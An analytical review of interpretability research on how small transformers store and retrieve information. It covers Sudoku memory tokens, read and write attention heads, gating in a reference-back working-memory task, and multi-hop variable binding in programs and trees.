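No run without memory tokens succeeded, and every run with 8 to 32 of them solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles. With 4 or 64 memory tokens, two runs succeeded and one collapsed. A run that collapses under settings that work in other runs has a training problem, so the runs without memory tokens could have failed for the same reason.

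Sapunov had already found a training problem of this kind. In earlier runs, the router started with a stopping probability of about 0.5, so tokens at first stopped after two passes. The number of passes soon rose to between five and seven, but most models got stuck at this shallow depth. Only 4 of 13 runs solved more than 20% of the puzzles. Lowering the initial probability to about 0.05 fixed this for models with 8 to 32 memory tokens, and all the runs in the table used this setting.

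The models without memory tokens still stopped after 7.8 passes on average, while those with 8 to 32 tokens used about 17 or 18, which looks like the same trap. However, Sapunov reports that models without memory tokens also failed when they had to complete a fixed number of passes, though the paper gives no scores for those runs.

The result shows that this architecture needs extra positions to learn the task. These positions could provide storage or additional computation, since the layer processes every memory token in each pass. Another experiment fits the computation explanation at least as well as the storage one. When Sapunov added a small penalty for each pass, the model with 8 memory tokens averaged 11.6 passes and solved 57.1% of puzzles, while the model with 64 averaged 8.25 passes and solved 54.9%. The total number of tokens multiplied by the number of passes changed little, rising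 from 1,032 to 1,196. Each setting had only one run.

Sapunov also limits the claim to this architecture, because other puzzle-solving models that reuse their layers work without memory tokens. The study includes no lesion test like the one on the translation model, so it is unclear how a trained Sudoku solver would perform if its memory tokens were removed or filled with vectors from another puzzle.

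### Comparing attention shares with even attention

To find out what the memory tokens do, Sapunov measured how each head of the best model with 16 memory tokens divided its attention in the final pass. Attention from a cell to memory is a read, and attention from a memory token to a cell is a write. Cells also attend to other cells, and memory tokens to other memory tokens.

These shares need something to compare them with. The model has 97 positions, 16 of them memory tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, memory would get 16/97, or 0.165, and cells would get 81/97, or 0.835. Sapunov doesn't make this comparison. The ratios in the following table are a separate calculation that divides each published share by its uniform baseline:

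| Head | Read share | Ratio to 0.165 | Write share | Ratio to 0.835 | Sapunov's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.32 | memory self-organisation |
| H1 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 0.97 | memory writer |
| H2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.31 | constraint propagation |
| H3 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.96 | memory writer |
| H4 | 0.34 | 2.06 | 0.55 | 0.66 | memory reader |
| H5 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.92 | mixed reading and constraints |
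| H6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.20 | column constraint |
| H7 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.89 | localised constraint |

Some evidence supports the label "reader" for H4, where cells give memory twice the attention that an even spread would. In a model that failed to learn the task, no head gave memory more than 0.16 of its attention. If that model also had 16 memory tokens, that is no more than an even spread would give.

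The two "writers" have no such support, because their write shares of 0.81 and 0.80 are slightly below what a head with no preference would show. Only H6 is above this baseline, and its memory tokens attend only to cells. Sapunov describes these memory tokens as passively observing the sequence and names the head after its column pattern. H6 is the strongest candidate for a writer under the convention that a write is memory attending to input.

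H1 and H5 also have nearly the same read shares (0.21 and 0.22) and write shares (0.81 and 0.77), but Sapunov's main grouping lists H1 as a writer and H5 as a reader. A figure caption gives H1's read share as 0.24 instead of 0.21 and describes H1 and H4 as focused on memory.

Sapunov explains the writer label by saying that "memory broadcasts to sequence", but this gets the direction of information flow backwards. Memory can broadcast to the puzzle only through the reader heads, in which cells attend to memory.

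Attention is furthest from even in heads H0, H2 and H6. In H0 and H2, memory tokens give 0.73 and 0.74 of their attention to memory tokens, including themselves, which is about 4.5 times the even share of 0.165. In H2 and H6, cells give almost no attention to memory. These heads treat the two kinds of token very differently, but the function of this difference can't be determined from these numbers.

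A head whose share is close to the baseline may still have a preference, because a total doesn't show how the attention is distributed. A memory token that gives 0.81 of its attention to cells might give 0.01 to each of the 81 cells, which would blend the whole puzzle together, or all 0.81 to a single cell, which could write one digit cleanly. H1 and H3 may well do the latter. Their largest single weights, or a map for each memory token, could provide evidence of this.

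Sapunov didn't ablate any heads, and the paper's appendix contains only puzzle grids that show the model filling in cells over successive passes. The labels and the recalculated ratios therefore can't show which heads the model uses.

### Baselines, thresholds and templates

Comparison with even attention has a precedent in language research. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, studied the 144 heads of the language model BERT and wanted one score for every kind of role. For each role they defined the group of tokens that a head with this role should attend to, such as the neighbouring words. They then divided the average attention to a token in the group by the average attention to any token. Since the weights add up to one, this is

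$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{share of attention on the group}}{\text{group size} / \text{sequence length}}$$

A head with no preference scores 1. The ratios for the Sudoku model are scores of this kind. The highest possible score depends on the group's size. Cells make up 83.5% of the positions in the Sudoku model, so a write score cannot exceed 1.20, which is H6's score, while a read score could reach 6. Using the same cut-off for both would make reading far easier to detect than writing.

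Pande and colleagues added a statistical test because average scores alone were misleading. One head's average score was above 3, but its scores varied so much between sentences that the test did not show that its true mean exceeded 3. They assigned a role to a head only if the test gave a p-value below 0.05. Sapunov does not report how much the shares vary between puzzles.

*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) includes a retrieval experiment in which each context token carries one of two tags, and the task depends on the tokens whose tag matches the query. Uniform attention, the baseline, would give each token a weight of about 0.0002, while a head that attended only to matching tokens would give each of them about 0.0004. Over 1,000 examples, two of the four heads put nearly all their attention on matching tokens, one preferred the opposite tag, and one showed almost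 no preference. The average over all four heads favoured matching tokens, so reporting only the average would have concealed the head that preferred the opposite tag.

Software can also assign such labels. Arrakis' *Read Write Heads*, the documentation of an interpretability tool, describes functions that label a head as a read or write head if it passes a threshold, 0.8 by default. Interpreting this threshold requires knowing what a head with no preference would score. In the Sudoku model, a head that spread its attention evenly would pass a threshold of 0.8 on attention from memory to cells and be labeled a write head.

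Some heads change labels when the same rule is applied to different data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labeled the heads of several language models by role, using statistics such as their attention to the previous token, the first token, and the last occurrence of the current token. With different data, 77% to 87% of the heads kept their labels. Between 35% and 63% of the heads were sinks, which attended mainly to the first token.

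Heads with a stable label can matter less to a task than heads picked at random. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared each head's attention with a template for "novelty", a pattern found while comparing language models with brain recordings. It labelled a head as a novelty head if the correlation with the template was above 0.5. Removing 800 novelty heads, about 16% of the model, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing random heads instead lowered it to below 50% in the median case.

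### Sorting without memory tokens

Patterns that resemble reading also appear in models without memory tokens, where the input positions serve as the store. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained small causal transformers to rearrange lists of items. Each item had one of five shapes, five colours and five textures. The main sorting task was to order the items by shape, then colour, then texture.

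The models were trained on lists of 5 to 25 items but had to handle lists of up to 50. To make this possible, Li and McClelland replaced the usual position numbers with random labels in ascending order, drawn from the full range up to 50. The labels gave the order of the items, and even the longer lists used only labels that had appeared in training.

A single layer with one head was enough for copying and reversing, with over 99% of item features correct on the longer lists. Sorting needed two layers. With one head in each, the model got 99.6% of the features right, compared with 76.5% for one layer with one head and 91.0% for one layer with two heads.

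While the model was producing the sorted list, the first of its two layers spread its attention over input items with the same shape as the current one, and the second attended almost exclusively to the item that had to come next. This pattern was consistent across lists and training runs. It suggests that the model first gathers information about a shape group and then fetches one item from it. Both steps are reads, since the output position takes information from the input positions.

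Li and McClelland also trained models on six tasks at once, with a task token at the start to indicate whether to copy, reverse, group or sort. They then set chosen attention weights to zero. In the best model, which had one head in the first layer and four in the second, they allowed the first layer to attend only to the task token and the second only to the next output item. Performance on grouping and sorting remained largely intact, so the second layer's read of the next item, together with information about the task, was nearly sufficient for both.

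They contrast this with the models trained only on sorting, whose first layer they describe as relying on items of the same shape. But they report ablations only for the six-task models, so their claim about the single-task models is an inference from the attention maps. The six-task result shows how that inference could be wrong.

Removing whole heads gave mixed results. One head in the second layer consistently attended to the first item of the next group, and removing it hurt performance on all the grouping and sorting tasks. Another head seemed redundant. Without it, the model did about as well as before when the researchers supplied the correct earlier outputs at every step, and clearly better when it had to continue from its own outputs. A model that solves its task well can therefore contain heads that don't help or even reduce its performance.

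### Statistical tests for pointers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaced visual inspection with explicit tests. Its Discrete Transformer makes such tests easier because it is much more restricted than an ordinary transformer. The residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each layer appends new numbers without changing the old ones. Training gradually sharpens the attention until every head selects a single position and copies one number from it. It then remains to find the rule each head uses to select that position.

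Zhang and colleagues tested for two rules, which they based on the location-based and content-based addressing of the Neural Turing Machine:

- A fixed-offset head always attends the same number of positions back. The test averages the attention over many inputs and checks whether enough of it falls on one diagonal of the map.
- A windowed-extremum head attends to the largest or smallest number among the last few positions. The test finds the true maximum or minimum in each example and counts how often the head chose it.

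The second test can detect a rule that is hard to see on a map. A head that always selects the largest recent number attends to different positions in different examples, so its average map may look blurred even though its behaviour is regular.

The researchers then turned each trained model into a Python program. They replaced every recognised head with its rule, fitted formulas to the small feed-forward components, and ran the program on test data. This also checks the labels, because a program built from wrong rules should give wrong answers. Most of the programs for whole-number tasks were 100% accurate. The exceptions included a program for division by three, at 67%, and one for a physics task with a magnetic field, at 2%.

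A head can have a clear attention pattern even when the model makes almost no use of its output. In the program for adding the last two numbers, both attention heads passed the fixed-offset test and fetched the previous number, but the final formula multiplied the first head's output by 1.00 and the second's by 0.01.

Some heads matched neither rule. In a task to compute the logical AND of bits, one head had a disordered map, and no later component used its output. Zhang and colleagues found that unmatched heads were noise or duplicates throughout their benchmark. Each number in the residual stream of their models has its own place, so they could establish this by tracing every later use. This check is much harder in an ordinary transformer, which adds the outputs of its heads together.

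The rule a model learns also depends on which components it has. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the unrestricted model fetched the previous number with a fixed-offset head and compared the two in its feed-forward component. When the researchers removed the feed-forward components, the model learned a head that attended directly to the larger number. Two models can therefore give the same answers even though one attends by position and the other by content.

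The tests can only detect rules on a predefined list. The original two rules did not include lookup by name, the operation needed to answer "y?" in the register example. For a task that required it, Zhang and colleagues added a third rule, in which a head selects the position whose key equals the requested one. The extracted program then returned the stored values with a typical error of about $10^{-10}$.

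## Interventions on a working-memory task

Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, studied lookup by name in small transformers without memory tokens. They trained the models on a memory test designed for people, then replaced the keys or queries of single items and checked whether the answers changed as a memory account predicts. An earlier version under the same title, by Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), analysed one model in detail and compared it with 20 others. The 2026 version added variants of the task in which a model can succeed without looking anything up by register name. Most of its argument depends on these variants.

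### The reference-back task

In the human version, which Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021) describe in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, participants see letters and other symbols one at a time and say whether each one matches the last item of its category that had a red frame. They then replace the remembered item with the new one if the new one's frame is red, and keep the old one if it is blue. They therefore remember two items, one from each category, and update each separately.

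In the model's version, two registers called Reg0 and Reg1 take the place of the categories. Each trial consists of four tokens: an instruction to store or ignore, a register, a symbol, and the answer, which the model must predict. Suppose that Reg0 holds Sym4 and Reg1 holds Sym3:

| Trial | Input | Register held | Answer | Reg0 afterwards | Reg1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store Reg0 Sym5 | Sym4 | different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
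| 2 | Store Reg1 Sym3 | Sym3 | same | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 3 | Ignore Reg1 Sym4 | Sym3 | different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 4 | Ignore Reg0 Sym5 | Sym5 | same | Sym5 | Sym3 |

The instruction comes first but takes effect only after the answer, so the model has to compare Sym4 with the contents of Reg1 even on trial 3. Any symbol can appear with either register, so the symbol alone doesn't determine its register.

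About two thirds of the correct answers are "different", so a model that always answered "different" would score 66%. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried was to answer "same" whenever an earlier Store trial contained the same register and symbol. It scores 80% and fails when the register has since received a different symbol. To score much higher, a model has to do more than track which pairs have occurred.

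In neuroscience, input gating controls what enters working memory and at which address, while output gating controls which stored item guides the response. In a transformer, input gating would be a selective write and output gating would be a selective read.

### A model with four heads

Soni and colleagues used the smallest model that could learn the task, to make analysis easier. It has two layers with two heads each, a causal mask, and no MLPs or layer normalisation. They trained it for 60 epochs on 100,000 sequences of ten trials, and the training signal came only from its answers.

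For the detailed analysis, the researchers chose a model that answered every test question correctly. In the first layer, each symbol's position gives 85.8% of its attention to its own trial. The vector at that position then combines the instruction, the register and the symbol. This is a write in the sense used for memory tokens, except that the information is stored at an ordinary input position.

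The read takes place in the second layer. The model predicts the answer from the position of the current symbol, and this position gives 70.2% of its attention to the trial that last stored something in the same register. The read is much less clean than in the hand-built lookup of x, where the right item received 99.8% of the attention. A model that only has to choose between "same" and "different" can tolerate more blending than one that has to reproduce a stored value.

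Soni and colleagues propose that the keys in the second layer determine what the model stores and under which address, while the queries determine what it reads. They tested this by path patching, replacing certain keys or queries in the second layer with those from a slightly altered sequence. The patch succeeds if the model gives the correct answer for the altered sequence.

### Three changes to keys and queries

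One example begins with three Store trials, which put Sym5 in Reg0, then Sym3 in Reg1, then Sym4 in Reg1. The fourth trial is a query about Reg1 and Sym4, and the correct answer is "same".

The researchers replaced only the keys of the third trial, a Store trial, with the keys it would have had with an Ignore instruction. If keys control storage, the model should now pass over Sym4, find Sym3 in Reg1 and answer "different", which it did. Attention moved away from the altered trial in every test case. This fits the unaltered model, where Store trials receive 86.8% of the second layer's attention and Ignore trials 0.4%, although the task uses the two instructions equally often.

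Next, the researchers changed only the third trial's keys, replacing them with the keys it would have had with Reg0 instead of Reg1. This made Sym3 the latest item under Reg1, and the model attended to it and answered "different". The same change to the second trial made no difference, because the third trial had put a newer item in Reg1. This shows that altering keys does not by itself change the answer. In the unaltered model, trials with the matching register receive 92.5% of the attention and trials with the other register receive 3.3%.

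Finally, they changed only the register in the query, from Reg1 to Reg0, and left the stored items alone. Attention moved from Sym4 to Sym5, and the answer became "different". Across the test set, the trial that the model originally read received 74.1% of the attention before the patch, and attention moved to the item in the other register afterward. Changing the current instruction or symbol in the query had no such effect, and no change to the query made the model attend to an Ignore trial.

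All three patches produced the predicted answer in 100% of cases. In the example, each successful patch changes "same" to "different", which could also happen if the patch prevented the model from finding a match. But the tests also include pairs where the answer must change from "different" to "same". In those, the model must find an item with the right symbol, so a failed lookup would give the wrong answer.

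### Contents and comparison

The patches test register addresses more thoroughly than register contents. Unlike the "y=9" test in the register example, none of them changes only a stored value. The closest one changes both the register in the question, to Reg0, and the symbol in the first trial, from Sym5 to Sym4. The model answers "same", as it should if Reg0 holds Sym4.

According to the figure's caption, however, this patch replaced only keys and queries. If so, the first trial's value vector still came from Sym5, and the model's answer depended on the symbol in the key. The keys would then help compare the symbols as well as serve as addresses.

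There is a separate reason to expect attention to take part in the comparison. Apart from computing attention weights, this model can only multiply vectors by fixed matrices and add them up. If the weights depended on the instruction, the register and the order of the trials but not on the symbols, the score for "same" over "different" would be a sum $f(s) + g(c)$, with one term for the stored symbol $s$ and one for the current symbol $c$. For two symbols A and B, correct answers would require

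$$f(A) + g(A) > 0, \qquad f(B) + g(B) > 0$$

$$f(A) + g(B) < 0, \qquad f(B) + g(A) < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives a positive total and adding the last two gives a negative one, but both totals consist of the same four terms. No $f$ and $g$ can satisfy all four inequalities, so some attention weights must depend on the symbols.

Soni and colleagues explain how the model selects an item, but they don't describe how it compares that item with the current symbol. Changing the current symbol in the query barely affected attention, so the comparison may involve the keys, the first layer, or shifts in attention too small to stand out.

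### Keys and queries always act together

Changing either the query or the key can change an attention score. Doubling every query and halving every key would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Assigning storage to the keys and retrieval to the queries may therefore seem arbitrary.

Soni and colleagues reply that storage and retrieval are "jointly necessary yet functionally dissociable". They argue that a brain can't retrieve an item that never entered memory either, but storage and retrieval are still separate operations. In the model, patching an item's keys makes that item unavailable or moves it to another register, while patching the query leaves the stored items in place and selects a different one.

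The reply holds if the claim is about where information enters the lookup. The stored item's instruction affects the lookup, but the current item's instruction has no effect through the query. The order of computation also supports the word "write", because the causal mask keeps information from later trials out of an earlier trial's key. An item therefore already carries its instruction and register before the question arrives.

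But input gating is weaker here than the term suggests. An ignored symbol stays in the sequence with its value vector, and its key only prevents later queries from attending to it. One could equally describe the model as keeping everything and filtering out ignored items when it reads, and all three patches would give the same results under either description. Similarly, replacing a register's contents means only that the newest match takes precedence, as in the hand-built lookup.

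### Variants that make registers unnecessary

Soni and colleagues trained the same architecture on two easier variants of the task to check whether any transformer trained on this kind of task would pass the patching tests, since every transformer has keys and queries.

In the split-set task, also called "ignore separated", Reg0 and Reg1 use separate sets of symbols, and Ignore trials use a third set, so the symbol alone indicates which register it belongs to and whether to store it. In the "ignore integrated" task, the registers still have separate symbols, but Ignore trials use the same symbols as Store trials. A model trained on this task must distinguish Store from Ignore, but it still does not need the register names.

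The models learned to gate only where their task required it. Those trained on the integrated variant passed the input-gating test but failed the output-gating test, and those trained on the fully separated variant did poorly on both. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the mechanism. These results are much stronger evidence than patching a single successful model, because the researchers predicted which parts of the mechanism the models trained on each variant would lack.

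They also tested how the models handled symbols in registers where they had never appeared during training. For comparison, they trained models on the full task but withheld some of the symbols from one register or the other. The test sequences mixed familiar and unseen pairings:

| Training task | Accuracy on unseen pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols withheld from a register | 99.7% | 99.8% |
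| Full task, 60% of symbols withheld from a register | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate symbols, ignore integrated | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Separate symbols, ignore separated | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The models trained on the full task learned both kinds of gating and handled the unseen pairings far better. If the mix of answers was similar to the original test's, 77.2% would be below the 80% that the best simple shortcut achieved on that test.

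Soni and colleagues added the 60% condition because the models with 5% withheld had seen 49 symbols in each register, compared with 25 in the integrated variant, which might have explained the gap. Withholding 60% left 35 symbols per register, and accuracy on unseen pairings remained high. These counts fit a pool of 50 symbols, in which case 20 of them still appeared in both registers. A model can learn from such symbols that a symbol and its register can vary independently, but the split-set models were never shown any.

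For that reason, the models may have had a memory despite their errors. Even with separate symbols, a model has to remember the last symbol it stored from each set. It could look that symbol up by its set and ignore the register name. Such a model would read from a memory but fail the output-gating test, which changes only the register name. Soni and colleagues think that the models trained on the fully separated variant memorised heuristics instead. They point to the drop to 80.8% on familiar pairings, which suggests that the unfamiliar items in the same sequence disrupted the model. Their tests don't identify what these models learned instead of gating.

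The comparison also does not show how much the gating itself contributes to generalisation. The full task both encouraged gating and provided direct evidence that symbols can move between registers. Comparing models with high and low gating scores that were trained on identical data would help to separate the effect of gating from the effect of that evidence.

### Twenty runs on the same data

Traylor and colleagues trained 20 such models on the full task, though they didn't test them on unseen pairings. The models differed only in their random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, with a mean of 97.72%.

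Every model then underwent two patching tests. One changed Store to Ignore in the keys of the stored item, and the other changed the register in the query. Both tests used only pairs of sequences with different correct answers. Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the other 15 models failed, with scores as low as 49%.

A model can thus be right at least 94% of the time without passing the tests for gating, so accuracy alone does not show whether it uses the mechanism found in the first model. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) cites similar findings for counting and addition, where results vary substantially with the random seed.

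A score of 49% could mean that the model uses the tested route on about half the sequences, or that the patch makes its answers roughly random. A patch with no effect would score 0%, because the model would keep giving the original answer.

The tests also check for the arrangement found in the first model. That model kept a second copy of each trial's information at the position of the answer, which Traylor and colleagues regard as a quirk that doesn't affect their analysis. Another model might rely more heavily on such copies and still give its original answer when only one of them changes. Traylor and colleagues say only that the failing models "may implement some other strategy that is not gating".

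Changes during training also give some support for a link between gating and performance. In many runs, the training loss fell sharply at the same time as the scores on both gating tests rose steeply. The researchers interpret this as the moment when the model learned to gate. Models without this drop took longer to learn the task and did not reach high gating scores. The timing suggests that gating is a large part of what the models learned at that point, but it can't show whether gating caused the drop or accompanied some other change.

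### A third register

With three registers instead of two, accuracy levelled off at 95.4%, and doubling the training made no real difference. The model could attend to the whole sequence, so it hadn't run out of storage. Soni and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning, because the model has to learn both how to label items when it stores them and how to retrieve them later, and neither skill is much use without the other.

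To test whether learning to manage two registers makes a third easier to learn, the researchers compared models trained from scratch on three registers with models first trained on two, using either the full task or the split-set variant. They averaged the results over 22 runs of each kind. Models first trained on the full two-register task exceeded 95% within the first few epochs on three registers and had the highest scores on the gating tests. Training first on the split-set variant helped much less.

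The split-set comparison is important because both groups had extra training and had already learned the basic elements of the task. But split-set training also teaches a model that each symbol belongs to one register, which the model then has to unlearn. Part of the difference between the groups could come from this habit rather than from the lack of a reusable gating mechanism.

Related work by the same group supports the idea that learning is the bottleneck. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) varied only the number of symbols a transformer had to maintain at once, while controlling for how complex the input looked. Although the model had full access to earlier input, it had more difficulty learning as the number of symbols rose.

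### A tiny model and the human brain

The perfect patching results come from one four-head model, selected because it made no errors, on a task without noise. Real text contains ambiguous names, irrelevant material and many competing values, and a larger model has more ways to recover information that a patch removes. In large language models, old values interfere with newer ones, and *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes the models' attention as a filter that works only while this interference is low.

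Even within the reference-back task, all sequences had ten trials, and the researchers did not test symbols entirely new to the model. Traylor and colleagues compare the task to a simpler one with a single register and two symbols, which similar transformers learned but couldn't reliably solve outside their training distribution. Soni and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept and leave other memory tasks and longer sequences to future work.

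They also compare the model to the brain. "Frontostriatal" in their title refers to circuits between the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In the theory they draw on, separate groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold different items, and the striatum helps control which group takes in new information and which one influences the response. The researchers liken the transformer's keys to these groups of neurons and its queries to the signals that select among them.

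The data support this comparison at the level of function. In earlier simulations, brain-inspired networks with gating had their clearest advantage when any symbol could go in any register, and the transformers learned gating under the same condition. But the prefrontal groups in the theory have limited capacity and change their contents, whereas the transformer keeps a separate vector for every trial, including the ignored ones. The patching experiments include no brain data, so they can't show that the two systems carry out these functions in a similar way.

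In the three-register experiments, the models generally scored lower on input gating than on output gating, whereas Soni and colleagues cite evidence that people find output gating harder to learn.

The role of the striatum in human gating is disputed. Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, scanned people doing a one-register version of the reference-back task. They found no evidence of striatal activity when participants switched from maintaining an item to being ready for a new one, which is when the striatum should open the gate according to the theory. The striatum did become active when participants replaced one item with another.

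## Interventions on tasks that follow a chain of references

Answering a question in the reference-back task takes one lookup, while following a chain of references takes several, each depending on the result of the one before. For example, a model might be given a program with the lines b=8, q=b and z=q and asked for the value of z. To answer 8, it has to get from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8.

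Two groups of researchers traced how small trained transformers follow chains of references, one using variable assignments in programs and the other using paths in trees. Both describe the model as advancing about one link per layer, so the number of layers would limit the length of the chain it can follow. The evidence is much stronger for trees than for programs.

### Learning to follow assignments

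Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a digit or an earlier variable to a single-letter variable, and the last line is a query such as "#z:". The number of hops is the number of assignments the answer depends on, so the query for z above needs three. Equal numbers of programs need one, two, three and four hops. The other lines are distractors, which form separate chains or branch off the queried chain, as k=q would.

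In early experiments with simpler programs, models could find the answer without following the names, for example by relying on the longest chain. The researchers made long distractor chains common so that models could no longer infer the answer from chain length.

The model has 12 layers with eight heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 37.8 million parameters. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered more than 99.9% of the test programs correctly. It got there in three phases:

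- During the first 800 steps, accuracy stayed at about 12%. The model learned only that the answer is a digit.
- Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, accuracy was about 56%. The model mostly chose the number on line 1, or the one on line 2 if that line contained a number.
- From step 34,000 onwards, accuracy rose from 56% to over 99%, whatever the number of hops and wherever the answer was.

The shortcut in the second phase works because line 1 always assigns a number and long chains tend to start early. With it, the model correctly answered over 90% of the programs whose answer was on line 1. The shortcut also made the model more accurate on long chains than on one-hop programs, although long chains should be harder for a model that follows names. Six training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases.

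### Tracing the number through the layers

Wu and colleagues traced the number with an interchange intervention. For each program, they made a second one that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, such as b=3 instead of b=8. They then ran the model on the original program but replaced one internal vector with the corresponding vector from its run on the second. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, that vector carried the number to the output.

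They tried this at every layer for the token after each equals sign in the chain, for the queried variable, and for the final colon, where the model predicts the answer. The number took one of two routes. If the answer was on line 1 and the chain had more than one hop, the number reached the colon by the end of the first layer. That is too early for the model to have followed several names, so this route is the shortcut from the second phase. In other programs, the number moved along the chain to some extent, from the "8" in b=8 to the "b" in q=b and then to the "q" in z=q.

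The researchers next replaced the output of one attention head at a time, using only programs with the answer after line 2. In their notation, head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. The number travelled as follows:

1. Head 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, head 7.7 carried it across the first hop.
2. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carried it across the second and third hops.
3. By layer 10, it was at the queried variable.
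4. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 moved it to the colon.

Head 8.3 took part in both the second and the third hop. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses similar representations at different points in the chain, as a general lookup would. But one layer can't carry a number across two hops in sequence, because it reads its input at every position before updating any of them. Head 8.3 must either serve different hops in different programs or copy the number to two lines at once from a position that already has it, and the averaged results don't show which.

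The query comes last, so the causal mask prevents anything at an earlier line from depending on which variable the query names. If the 8 reaches the line z=q when the query names z, it also reaches that line when the query names another variable. The model must therefore pass numbers along distractor chains too. This makes this movement of numbers a write in the same sense as in the reference-back model.

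### Separate directions for names and numbers

A later line can find the 8 by looking for b only if the position of the 8 holds information about both the number and the name. *Assign and Add* (2026) traces how this happens in the weights of a small transformer that looks up variables and adds their values. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of its number, and the second layer finds the number by matching names, as an induction head does.

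Wu and colleagues tested whether their model stores numbers and variable names separately. They reduced the vectors at the positions after the equals signs to 256 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They trained one classifier to predict the number and another to predict the variable name, with a penalty that pushed each to use few components. The first used 10 components and the second used 26, matching the numbers of digits and letters in the task.

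The classifiers show only that the information is present, so the researchers swapped the selected components between pairs of programs and left the rest of each vector unchanged. The swaps succeeded in 92.17% of cases for the number components and 87.08% for the name components.

These swaps come closer to testing memory than the tracing experiment does, because they change the address and the contents separately. A control that swapped the same number of randomly chosen components would make them more convincing, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't specify which answer counted as a success when the name changed. A strict test would change the name held at the position of the 8 in b=8 from b to d. A later request for d should then return 8, and a request for b should not.

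### Is the residual stream an addressable memory?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to use its residual stream as an addressable memory. Millière and Buckner had already described transformers in general this way. Their example was the induction head, which works the same regardless of the tokens.

The component swaps, the reuse of head 8.3 and an experiment with new variable-number pairs all support the description. In the experiment, the researchers withheld 10% of the pairs from training and tested the model on programs that included the withheld pairs. Accuracy was about the same as for a model trained on all pairs, so the model can store a number under a name it never saw paired with that number in training.

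But the memory account doesn't explain everything the model does, because the model kept using the line-1 shortcut to the end of training. In programs with the answer on line 1, replacing the vector at the colon after the first layer still changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The line-2 shortcut mattered only early in training.

The surviving shortcut also causes errors. In tests on programs of 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high if the answer was on line 2 or later. If it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A memory that finds values by name should work equally well for every line, but here the general mechanism apparently doesn't take over when the shortcut fails.

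Wu and colleagues describe the general mechanism as built on top of the shortcut, which it overrides when the answer is elsewhere. The tracing experiment doesn't test this directly, because it changes only the number that is the correct answer. Changing the number on line 1 of a program whose answer is on line 9, for example, would show whether the model still sends the first number to the colon and later cancels it.

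The interventions also leave a gap in four-hop programs, where the traced signal disappears after the second link. Replacing the vector at the third or fourth line of the chain doesn't change the answer. In a separate analysis of how the mechanism develops during training, the paper describes the signal at these deeper positions as weakened. The model still solves these programs. They make up a quarter of the test set, so an overall accuracy of 99.9% implies at least 99.6% on them, even if they account for every error. The number therefore reaches the answer by some route that replacing one position at a time doesn't reveal. Several positions might hold copies, so that changing one isn't enough, or the number might skip the later lines.

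The researchers also trained linear probes to recover the value of every variable from the vector at the end of each line. The best layer gave 30.87% accuracy for single variables and 8.90% for the complete state of the program. They suggest that the model tracks only the assignments it needs. But the causal mask prevents the model from using the query when it processes earlier lines, so it can't determine there which assignments will be relevant. A simpler explanation also fits the result: the model leaves values spread over the lines and never gathers them in one place. An addressable memory doesn't require values to be gathered, so the probes' low accuracy is evidence against a central table of variables but not against an addressable memory.

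### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a task in which the search starts from the question. The input lists the 15 edges of a 16-node binary tree, each as a parent followed by its child. It then names one leaf as the goal, followed by the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, node by node. At a fork, it must work out which branch leads to the goal before it predicts the next node, without writing down any intermediate steps.

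Because every node has only one parent, the simplest method is backward chaining, which starts at the goal and climbs from each node to its parent.

The model has six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The researchers' formula gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$ labelled trees of this size, so the model can't have memorised a meaningful share of them.

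Suppose that the tree contains the edges B→C and C→G, and that G is the goal. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the model works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the head copies each parent to the position of its child. The position of G in the edge C→G now also holds C. The head also copies the goal to the final position.
2. In the second layer, the final position looks for the edge whose child is G and retrieves the parent, C.
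3. In the third layer, it looks for the edge whose child is C and retrieves B. Later layers continue in the same way.

The researchers call the heads in the second and later layers "deduction heads". These heads work like induction heads but copy what came before the match instead of what came after it. Because the first layer is used for preparation, a model with $L$ layers can climb $L - 1$ edges, or five in this case.

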